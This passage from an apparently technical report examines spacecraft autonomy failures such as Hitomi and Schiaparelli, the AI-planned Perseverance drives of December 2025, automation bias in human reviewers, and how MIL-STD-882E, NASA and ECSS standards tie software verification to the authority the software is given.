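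Hitomi determined its orientation by combining gyroscopes, which measure rotation, with star trackers, which identify the stars in view. Gyroscopes have small errors, so the software estimated the error from the star tracker's readings and subtracted it. Designers had tuned this calculation to settle quickly after each turn and leave more time for observing. As a result, the estimated error briefly became too large before new star readings corrected it.

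At about 03:22, Hitomi finished turning towards a new target while out of contact with the ground. At about 04:10, its star tracker began supplying readings, then stopped almost immediately. The estimated error stayed at a high value that should have been temporary, and the software calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour when it was in fact still. The software used the reaction wheels to counter this supposed rotation, which set Hitomi turning.

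The star tracker was working again within about four minutes. But the software rejected any star reading more than one degree from its own estimate, and an error growing at 21.7 degrees an hour passes one degree in under three minutes. The software therefore rejected correct readings and kept its false estimate. A separate Sun sensor could have revealed the rotation, but its accurate field of view was narrower than the range of angles Hitomi used for observing. To avoid needless interruptions, the designers had based the safe-mode decision on the calculated Sun direction instead.

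The wheels accumulated momentum, and the magnetic devices that normally removed it couldn't work properly because the attitude estimate was wrong. By the last contact, which ended at 10:04, the momentum had reached 93 percent of its limit. When it passed the limit, the software was authorized to switch to a safe mode that used thrusters. JAXA's simulation puts the switch between 10:06 and 10:10, although another part of its report places it during the last contact.

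The safe mode might still have saved the satellite, but its thruster settings were wrong. The thrusters sped up the rotation instead of slowing it, until both solar panels and other parts broke off. JAXA estimates that this happened at about 10:37, half an hour after the switch and six and a half hours after the first false estimate.

Operators had sent the settings 27 days earlier, on 28 February, after Hitomi extended a long boom that changed its balance. One software tool produced some negative numbers, which the operator should have made positive before entering them in a second tool. The operator was doing this job for the first time, with development tools that had no manual, and didn't know about the conversion. A colleague asked orally for a simulator run but didn't explain that the new settings needed checking. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that nobody had verified them.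 A simulation of the thruster response would have exposed the error.

Better ground supervision could have saved Hitomi before it entered safe mode. Ground stations received telemetry showing that the satellite was pointing the wrong way during three passes after the false estimate, the first at 05:49. But JAXA was using the overseas stations only to measure the orbit, and nobody was monitoring the telemetry. During design, the project had considered an automatic response to long gaps in star readings, but decided that operators could deal with them instead. It then failed to communicate the procedure properly to operations staff.

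Requiring operators to approve the safe mode would have been less useful, because they had no reason to suspect the thruster settings. Approving the standard emergency response would have meant approving the command that destroyed the satellite. Making the software wait for the next contact might have helped by accident, because Hitomi was turning only about once every 17 hours. On a satellite with correct settings, the same wait would only have prolonged a power shortage.

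### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli was a European test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016*, by ESA's Inspector General (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), gives a timeline of its descent.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Software triggers the parachute. As it inflates, the lander swings faster than its gyroscope can measure. |
| 14:46:19 | Software turns on the landing radar. |
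| 14:46:46 | Software accepts the radar data after they fail a consistency check for more than five seconds. |
| 14:46:49 | Lander releases its parachute and rear shell. |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start. |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres above the ground. |
| 14:47:28 | Lander hits the surface at about 150 metres per second. |

When the lander swung too fast, the gyroscope's measuring unit set a flag to show it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the guidance software treated the lander as rotating in one direction at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. Engineers had expected the flag to stay set for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed set long enough for the software to build up an attitude error of about 165 degrees and calculate that the lander was almost upside down.

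The software found altitude by multiplying the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of the lander's angle from vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a true distance of 3.7 kilometres became an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres. No check rejected the negative result. The software detected that the radar and its own estimate disagreed, but engineers had assumed that any disagreement would be the radar's fault, and there was no check on the lander's attitude. Because landing was impossible without the radar, the rule was to accept its data anyway.

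Schiaparelli's software had authority to release the parachute below a calculated altitude, and its altitude estimate of −3.6 kilometres, which is below ground level, easily met that condition. The software could also stop the thrusters once the lander's combined potential and kinetic energy fell below a threshold. At −3.6 kilometres on Mars, potential energy is about −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at impact speed, kinetic energy is only about 11,000 joules per kilogram, so the total was negative and the thrusters stopped as soon as the control logic allowed. They had fired for three seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

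The false attitude caused the lander to release its parachute after about 85 seconds, and the lander crashed 39 seconds later. Ground approval could not have helped, because a message and reply take six minutes even when Mars is closest, and the entire descent should have taken slightly less than that. Only the people who wrote, tested and approved the landing rules beforehand could have prevented the crash.

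Schiaparelli's engineers had several opportunities to catch the problem. When the project accepted the gyroscope unit, nobody measured how long its saturation flag stayed up, and nobody tested the unit's behaviour at its limit after delivery. The test bench could check the unit's electrical connections but not feed it simulated motion. The project's own simulations had already produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, but engineers thought they had enough margin. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later ran a better parachute model, many cases exceeded the gyroscope's limit. Tolker-Nielsen's inquiry also concluded that Schiaparelli might have landed safely even with a wrong estimate of its attitude, if the software had checked for impossible values and had a backup way to land.

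### Two losses with people in the loop

The case of SOHO, a European-American solar observatory about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, suggests that having people make more of the decisions would not necessarily have prevented these failures. In June 1998, controllers were carrying out maintenance with command sequences that engineers had modified to extend the mission. NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013) describes two critical errors in the changes. One left a gyroscope, Gyro A, switched off when the spacecraft would need it, and the other made a fault-detection setting on Gyro B wrong by a factor of twenty.

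The wrong setting produced a false alarm, which put SOHO into an emergency mode. ESA's *SOHO spacecraft observations interrupted* (1998) explains that this mode uses a Sun sensor to guide the thrusters as they point the spacecraft back at the Sun. During the recovery, however, the control system relied on Gyro A. Controllers saw that the two gyroscopes disagreed, concluded that Gyro B had failed and switched it off, although it was the one still measuring rotation. The spacecraft then spun up, lost power and stopped communicating. Furniss, reporting on the investigation, described an "erroneous decision" that disabled part of the failure detection system.

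Controllers had time to prevent the loss. The first emergency began late on 24 June, Universal Time, roughly five hours before they lost contact, and signals took only about five seconds each way. They could have prevented the loss at any point in the emergency by checking whether Gyro A was spinning. The investigation board concluded that nothing had gone wrong on board and that ground errors had caused the loss of attitude control (ESA, 1998). Each change to the command sequences had been verified separately in a simulator, but nobody had tested them together.

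SOHO is a real example of the shared errors that weaken the case for human review. The same gyroscope readings misled both the control system and the controllers, so the controllers' judgement was not an independent check. But they had time to recover the spacecraft. ESA's *SOHO pointing at the Sun again* (1998) reports that on 16 September SOHO again responded to commands to face the Sun.

NASA lost its Mars Global Surveyor after an error in a June 2006 update. The spacecraft had orbited Mars for nine years when operators tried to make two onboard copies of some antenna settings match. They sent the update to the wrong memory address, which corrupted two other parameters. NASA's review board reported in 2007 that the error went unnoticed for five months. On 2 November 2006, a routine command moved the solar panels, and one of the corrupted parameters let a panel drive against its mechanical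 stop.

The spacecraft's software diagnosed a jammed panel and entered safe mode, in an orientation that exposed one battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the charging current. Within hours both batteries ran down. The second corrupted parameter had misdirected the antenna, so the spacecraft couldn't report what was happening. The board found that operators had followed their procedures, which were inadequate to catch the mistake. Comparing the memory before and after the update could have revealed the mistake at any time in those five months.

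This was as much a failure of autonomous action as the loss of Hitomi was. In both cases, people uploaded a bad parameter, and an automatic safe mode later made the error fatal. Human error and autonomous error are therefore harder to separate than the grouping of these cases implies.

### The six cases compared

| Spacecraft | Wrong data | Wrong parameters | Wrong logic or commands | Time from error to harm | Could ground approval have helped? |
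|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR | None at the abort | Limit on sideways acceleration too low | Abort script left thrusters in control of attitude | Abort in under a second; fuel loss over about 8.5 hours | Not with the abort; probably not with the dumps |
| DART | GPS velocity off by 0.6 m/s | Gain too low; waypoint too small | Collision avoidance used the faulty navigation data | Under 11 hours | Probably, before the close approach |
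| Hitomi | False rotation of 21.7 degrees an hour | Thruster settings had wrong signs | Software rejected correct star readings | 6.5 hours; about 30 minutes after safe mode began | Yes, before safe mode, if someone had read the telemetry |
| Schiaparelli | Attitude wrong by about 165 degrees | Gyroscope flag stayed up too long | No check for negative altitude | 85 seconds to parachute release; about two minutes to impact | No |
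| SOHO | Readings from a gyroscope that was off | Gyro B setting wrong by a factor of 20 | Commands left Gyro A off | About five hours | People were in control and chose wrongly |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Sound panel diagnosed as jammed | Update corrupted two parameters | Safe mode could overheat a battery | Five months unnoticed, then hours | People had already approved the faulty update |

Every case in the table involved wrong parameters. The NEAR board warned that such errors can be "every bit as deadly as errors in compiled code" and wanted parameters reviewed and tested as carefully as code. A late or in-flight change also contributed in every case except Schiaparelli's. Engineers altered DART's gain shortly before launch, and the other four teams changed scripts, settings or memory after launch. Even thorough verification would have missed the post-launch changes if it ended at launch.

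Only some of these spacecraft had too little time for ground approval. NEAR's abort and Schiaparelli's landing had to happen without it, so the only protection was to get the software and its settings right beforehand. DART and Hitomi had hours to spare, so their projects could have kept the human check they gave up. Both investigations also recommended onboard checks that use sensors independent of the main navigation system.

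The cases support stronger verification of actions that take effect without approval, but they are weaker evidence about advanced autonomy. None of the six spacecraft was running a planner that devised its own actions, unlike Deep Space One when its Remote Agent deadlocked in 1999. The six spacecraft relied on stored responses and control loops, many of them part of the fault protection that a spacecraft has even at Level 0 of Baker and Phillips's scale. A planner would add new ways to fail and would still depend on the same kinds of sensors and parameters.

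Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these accidents either, because investigators write long reports about losses but successful recoveries are seldom counted. The NEAR board mentions that the spacecraft had entered safe mode several times on its way to Eros, but only to criticise the team for still having no recovery plan. The four failures could mean that one automatic response in 40 fails, or one in 40,000, and these reports don't contain enough information to tell which.

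A successful landing can also leave faults undiscovered. Tolker-Nielsen's inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the gyroscope's flag had stayed up for only the expected 15 milliseconds. The spacecraft's unrealistic parachute model and missing altitude check would then probably have gone unnoticed, and ESA planned to reuse much of the guidance design on its next Mars lander.

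## How is a system that only advises checked, and how reliable is the human check?

An advisory system is safe if its proposals are usually sound and the people who approve them stop most of the unsound ones. Engineers can test the software on past data, then run it on a live mission without giving it authority. They can also check each plan before sending it. The reviewers need testing too. SOHO's controllers, for example, had hours to find their error and still switched off the wrong gyroscope.

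### Past data and parallel running

Replaying archived telemetry is usually the cheapest test. Engineers feed old measurements to the software and compare its diagnoses with the faults that actually occurred. A single accuracy figure can mislead because faults are rare. Suppose an archive covers 10,000 orbits and a battery cell was failing during five of them. A program that never reported a fault would be correct for 99.95 percent of the orbits but would miss all five in which the cell was failing. Engineers therefore have to count missed faults and false alarms separately, using data that wasn't used to tune the software.

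Archived data is more useful for testing diagnoses and forecasts than for testing plans. Old telemetry shows whether a voltage kept falling. But if the planner would have switched batteries and the operators did not, the archive cannot show what would have happened, so engineers need a simulator to test plans. Anderson and Simske (2025), in *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations*, propose a cycle in which engineers simulate part of a mission, compare the software's decisions with those of human experts, refine the software and repeat with harder cases.

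For the flight itself, Anderson and Simske recommend parallel running, in which the software receives live data and makes decisions but cannot carry them out. Engineers compare its decisions with those of the people or older software in charge. Anderson and Simske suggest starting with low-risk tasks such as scheduling.

Perseverance's global localization software went through a similar process. It finds the rover's position by matching camera images to an orbital map, and it runs on a commercial processor with unreliable memory. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that engineers ran the program repeatedly on Mars in November 2025 and found no sign of corrupted memory. In February 2026, after two runs had agreed, the rover merged a result into the position estimate it uses for driving for the first time.

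Parallel running produces evidence slowly. A planner that makes one decision a day provides only 90 comparisons in 90 days. Even if all 90 are good, by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as about one in 30. When the planner and the operators disagree, someone has to work out which was right. If the operators saw the planner's proposal before deciding, they may have agreed only out of deference.

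Running a planner in parallel also doesn't show how one of its errors might lead to the next, because each new decision starts from the state in which the operators left the spacecraft. This is a serious problem if the project later wants to let the planner act, but it hardly matters if the planner remains advisory, since people will continue to correct its course.

### One plan or every plan

Neither test covers every situation. But reviewers of an advisory system's proposal need to establish only that one plan is safe for the spacecraft in its present state, whereas an acting system needs evidence that covers every plan it might make.

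If a rover's route has 20 waypoints and the planner can choose among three reasonable positions for each, there are about 3.5 billion possible routes. At one minute per simulation, a single computer would need about 6,600 years to try them all, and would have to start again for the next day's terrain. Checking only the route the planner proposes takes one minute, but this works only if the simulator and the reviewers can detect a bad route.

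### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

Perseverance's human planners normally lay out a trail of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send it to the rover. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, engineers at JPL gave this job to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a language made for Mars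 rovers.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it was to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route. These are different checks, because commands can be compatible with the software and still lead the rover into soft sand. A simulation can predict only the hazards that its terrain model contains.

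The engineers also reviewed the routes themselves and made minor changes. In one place, ground-level images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Anthropic says Claude did not have these images, but JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic's account is more specific and probably more accurate here. If so, the reviewers improved the route because they had evidence that Claude lacked.

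Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Claude planned the route on Earth, in an advisory role, and never controlled the rover. Between waypoints, Perseverance's own navigation software, AutoNav, could steer around obstacles without ground approval, which is acting autonomy. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) merges the two systems when it calls the route "planned and executed entirely" by the AI model.

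AutoNav protected the drives against some of the hazards of a badly placed waypoint, but not all. Maimone and colleagues explain that in its standard mode, the rover avoids obstacles that its stereo cameras can detect from the shape of the ground, and "keepout zones" that human planners mark beforehand. Soft sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009, but it may have a harmless shape. AutoNav might well have missed the danger that the engineers' correction near the ripples dealt with.

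Two successful drives are very weak evidence about Claude's error rate. With 95 percent confidence, they rule out only failure rates above 78 percent, and the routes sent to Mars already included the engineers' corrections. The engineers could approve these drives without knowing Claude's error rate because they had good reason to believe that the two particular routes were safe.

### Experiments on automation bias

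Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not report it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often people follow a computer aid's wrong advice and how often they miss events it fails to announce. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. Aviation Today (2000) reports that students with the aid followed about 65 percent of its deliberately wrong instructions and missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce. Students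 without the aid missed only 3 percent of the same events.

A report to NASA by Skitka, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. But the aid gave correct advice on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. Human supervision added less than one correct response, because the students caught nearly six of the aid's 12 errors but mishandled about five events on which its advice was correct.

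The missed events show that a system without authority can still do harm. Operators may stop checking battery voltages themselves once a planner monitors them. If the planner then misses a failing cell, the spacecraft could be worse off than if it had no planner.

Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today describes a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other indicators to consult. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

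Skitka also tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce errors significantly, and neither did instructing students to verify the advice or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Students who were taught about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who weren't, but they were no better at noticing what the aid had missed. A mission that relies on a second signature should therefore check that two reviewers catch more errors than one.

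A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improved routine performance, but people did worse when the automation broke down and they had to take over. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown averaged −0.34. It reached −0.90 in experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also chose an action, although that figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Both kinds of software can be advisory, but operators who receive only a diagnosis still have to work out the remedy, which probably keeps them better prepared to take over than approving a finished plan would.

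Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. Few of the experiments concern spacecraft. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, which tested how people control a simulated robotic arm, notes that researchers had studied the question in aviation and medicine but not extensively in space.

Experiments with AI advice have produced very different rates of error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms beside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice, and could then change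 their answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25 percent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, and could revise their estimate after seeing the AI's.

| Experiment | Reviewers | When they saw the advice | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 40 students with the aid | While doing the task | They followed 65% of wrong instructions |
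| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | While reading the image | Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | After giving their own answer | Automation bias in 3.9% of cases for cadets and 9.0% for the public |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Medical experts, 560 assessments | After making their own estimate | It overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments |

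The low figures are not directly comparable with the high ones. The 7 percent is a share of all AI-assisted assessments, including those with correct advice, whereas Skitka's 65 percent is a share of the wrong instructions only. Still, part of the gap is probably due to whether people made their own decision before or after seeing the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's mistakes if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation.

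Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A reviewer who does this with a spacecraft's plans would delay good ones, and when a battery is failing, the delay could be as harmful as approving a bad plan.

### When approval is weak

Approval is weakest when reviewers have no independent way to check the advice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company tables. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell, since the right number was in front of them. They caught only 31 percent of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for choosing a figure. Similarly, rover drivers may easily notice a waypoint on top of a boulder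 but miss a plan that depends on a wrong estimate of wheel grip.

Training reviewers does not make up for missing evidence. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, tested a more promising remedy. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a rating based on three other AI models. They scored significantly higher than the rest. A second diagnosis from different sensors might help spacecraft reviewers in the same way, provided it does not share the first one's errors.

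Lack of time makes mistakes worse, though not always more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as the others, but their resulting estimates were further from the truth. Perseverance's operators have reason to worry about time because their team has lost staff. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which they describe as a 53.2 percent reduction, and that budget cuts allowed the project to replace only 40 percent of them. Engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time needed to plan a route. Operators could use the time saved for closer review, but Anthropic expects them to fit in more drives.

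More drives mean more proposals, and a reviewer's attention is limited. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. A team that approves one rover route a day can study it for hours, but an operator who receives four proposals from each of 50 satellites during an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes per proposal.

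The approval procedure can encourage people to accept bad advice. Beck and colleagues found that participants let more errors through when they had to type in the correct figure to reject a wrong one. Control room operators would have the same incentive if they could approve a plan with one click but had to explain every rejection in writing.

A long record of correct advice may make reviewers less alert, and this weakness may be the hardest to remove because it comes from the software's success. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Beck and colleagues found no effect from the accuracy of the first three suggestions, but three is a very short record. If a planner makes one proposal a day and one in 1,000 is hazardous, its reviewer will see a hazardous one about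 every three years. Skitka's students met a wrong instruction or a missed event about once in every eight events, so her experiment can't show how alert people remain over years of sound advice.

Better software may not make an advisory system safer. Suppose engineers reduce hazardous proposals from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, but reviewers grow complacent and catch 75 percent of them instead of 95 percent. In both cases, one in every 20,000 proposals is hazardous and gets past the reviewers.

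### How far verification may lean on the reviewer

Verification of an advisory system should rely on human reviewers only as far as the project has measured what errors they catch. To measure this, a test team should slip wrong plans in among the real ones in the control room, at the normal pace of work, and remove them before transmission. The results should be reported separately for each kind of error, because reviewers who catch nearly every misplaced waypoint may catch few faulty assumptions about the soil, and an average would hide this. One test before launch is not enough, because reviewers can become more complacent with experience.

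If reviewers catch only 35 percent of a certain kind of error, as the students in Skitka's study did with wrong instructions, their review reduces the risk from such errors by about a third. The software then needs almost as much verification as a system that acts without approval.

Human approval can't catch faults that the software never reports, so a project has to verify fault detection as fully as it would for a system that acts without approval. It should also keep the simple alarms and routine telemetry checks that operators used before they had the planner.

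Projects can also make the review more independent. For example, Perseverance's planners could mark their keepout zones from ground-level images before they look at Claude's route. They would then judge the dangers without being influenced by the route, and a simple program could flag any place where it enters a marked zone. This would take less time than planning the whole route by hand.

The engineers reviewing the December drives had nearly everything that makes human approval a strong check: one route to examine per drive, images that the planner apparently lacked, a simulator, and long experience planning such routes themselves. That experience may be hard to preserve, because Anthropic lists less time spent on training among the benefits of using Claude. Future reviewers may never have planned a drive without Claude, so a mission that relies on their judgement would have to keep them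 practising route planning.

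## How do standards tie the amount of verification to the authority software is given?

Before a flight, a project rarely knows how often its software will fail or how many errors reviewers will catch. Safety standards therefore grade software by what engineers can judge from the design, mainly how much harm a failure could do and whether anything could stop it in time. The higher the grade, the more verification the project must do.

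The link to authority is clearest in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers all defence systems, and the US Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) adapts it for military space programmes. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 of September 2023 as the current edition. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, so another revision may follow.

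### Severity and control

Engineers normally rate a risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with how much control the software has over hardware. The Department of Defense explains that the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, and that engineers can't estimate it from historical data because most software is specific to one application.

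Severity has four grades. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, critical if it could cost between $1 million and $10 million, marginal if it could cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and negligible below that. Injuries and environmental damage have their own thresholds. Control has five categories, numbered in the reverse order of the autonomy levels, so category 1 has the most authority. Each combination of severity and control gives a software criticality index, shown in the last four columns.

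| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to intervene before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
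| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a separate controller must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with redundant protection in both cases | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

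At index 1, the project must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

A project that skips some of this work may still be able to use the software. If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the project must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the high risk. A representative of the system's users must also agree to that acceptance.

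The categories apply to individual functions, so they avoid a weakness of Baker and Phillips's scale, which puts safe mode at the bottom. Safe mode would fall into category 1 or 2 because it controls hardware without approval, while a far more sophisticated planner that only makes proposals would usually fall into category 3 or 4.

### One thruster function under five arrangements

Suppose software on a $200 million spacecraft measures unwanted rotation and calculates which thrusters to fire, and for how long, to stop it. A firing in the wrong direction could spin the spacecraft until its solar panels break off, as happened to Hitomi. That loss would be catastrophic under the standard's cost threshold. The next table applies the matrix to this spacecraft and to one worth $5 million, whose loss would be critical. The calculation is the same in every row.

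| What happens to the calculated firing | Control category | Index for the $200 million craft | Index for the $5 million craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators receive it as a suggestion, and the craft is safe if they do nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Operators must release the command, and the craft has redundant, independent protection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Operators must send the command immediately to prevent a loss | 2 | 1 | 2 |
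| The software fires the thrusters, and an independent monitor has time to stop it | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The software fires the thrusters, and nothing can stop it in time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the expensive spacecraft, letting the software act on its own instead of only suggesting actions changes the index from 3 to 1, so the project must also analyze the design and the code. Index 3 already required in-depth tests, and the matrix sets no number of tests for any index. In the earlier calculation, losing reviewers who caught 95 percent of errors meant the software needed 20 times as many failure-free trials. MIL-STD-882E also requires more verification when software gains authority, but it doesn't support the factor of 20 because it adds kinds of evidence instead of trials.

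Two projects with the same index could therefore do very different amounts of work. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the standard for defining few specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from a car industry standard. The US military's own supplement, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), gives guidance on carrying out the software tasks.

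An independent monitor does not change the index for the expensive spacecraft, but it moves the cheaper one from index 1 to index 2, which requires less analysis. When the possible loss is catastrophic, software that can fire the thrusters by itself needs the full analysis even if a monitor might stop it.

The matrix also leaves out losses that the software would prevent by acting quickly. If a spacecraft near Mars is spinning faster and faster, and permission to fire its thrusters would take 40 minutes to arrive, software that fires them without waiting may well be the safer choice, but it would still have an index of 1. This is consistent with the Department of Defense's statement that the matrix is not an assessment of risk. The index determines how thoroughly engineers must look for errors, and the project has to decide separately whether the software or the operators should act.

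### Whether a safeguard lowers the class

Under MIL-STD-882E, a human check can move software into category 3 only if the system also has redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition and more than one source of the safety information. A check by operators who see only the telemetry that the software used would not qualify.

The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard by design, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then add warnings. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and projects should avoid relying on these alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Ground approval relies largely on procedure and training, so by this ranking it should not be the only protection against losing an expensive spacecraft.

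NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) has no scale of control. It classifies software as safety-critical if the software meets any one of five criteria:

- It causes or contributes to a hazardous condition.
- It controls or mitigates a hazardous condition.
- It controls safety-critical functions.
- It mitigates damage after a hazardous event.
- It detects and reports a potentially hazardous state, and takes corrective action.

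NASA's definition of "safety-critical" includes mission failure, so the standard can apply even when nobody is aboard. The acting thruster function qualifies. The advisory version takes no corrective action itself, so it doesn't meet the last criterion, but it could meet the first because a bad suggestion can contribute to a hazardous spin.

This standard does not reduce the required verification by a fixed amount when software needs ground approval to act. According to a note, projects should consider independent protection, including "administrative" protection, when they define the system's hazards. A project could presumably argue at that stage that operators would stop a bad command. But if the hazard analysis still finds that the software contributes to a hazard, the software is safety-critical, and there is no intermediate grade for software that people supervise. The project must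 then meet requirements that depend on both this finding and a separate classification of the software.

NASA's definition of software also includes associated data, so thruster settings like those that destroyed Hitomi could fall under the same requirements as the code.

The European standard *Software product assurance* (ECSS, 2025) uses four categories of function, from I to IV, based on how severe the consequences of failure would be. Software for a category I function is normally in class A, the most critical, and software for categories II, III and IV is in classes B, C and D, respectively. According to an ECSS handbook (2017), classification is meant to focus engineering and assurance work on the most critical items.

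A safeguard, which ECSS calls a compensating provision, lowers the software's class by one for functions in categories I to III. The safeguard can be hardware, other software or an operational procedure, provided it meets conditions in ECSS's dependability and safety standards, so ground approval could count. If the thruster function were in category II, its software would be in class B when it acted alone and class C when operators had to approve each firing. Adding a hardware safeguard as well would not lower the software to class D.

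If the safeguard is itself software, it takes the class that the main software would have had without it. A monitor that lets a thruster controller drop from class A to class B must meet the requirements for class A. The project still has to verify some software to the highest standard, but that software can be simpler than the controller.

How much work a lower class saves depends on the software's original class. ECSS has 30 clauses on software dependability and safety, the handling of critical software, and verification. All 30 apply to classes A and B, 28 apply to C, and 14 apply to D. Human approval therefore removes none of these clauses for a category I function, two for category II, and 14 of the 28 for category III, where a failure would do less harm. A separate ECSS software engineering standard makes further distinctions between the classes, so A and B are not the same in every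 respect.

| Standard | What determines the grade | Effect of ground approval | Effect of a software safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity of the accident and degree of software control | Can move software to category 3 if there is also redundant, independent protection | Can move software from category 1 to 2, which doesn't change the index for catastrophic losses |
| NASA | Any one of five hazard criteria, plus a separate software classification | Counts only when the project defines its hazards | Same as for ground approval |
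| ECSS | Severity of the function's failure | Lowers the class by one | Lowers the class by one, but the safeguard takes the higher class |

All three grading rules allow for human approval in some way, but none depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Under ECSS, a control room that stops 35 percent of bad thruster commands could get the same reduction as one that stops 95 percent, if both met the standard's conditions.

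### What Europe requires of autonomous functions

ECSS covers onboard autonomy in its operability standard, which defines levels E1 to E4. Operability is how well people on the ground can run the spacecraft. The standard requires autonomous functions to behave in ways that operators can predict, observe and control.

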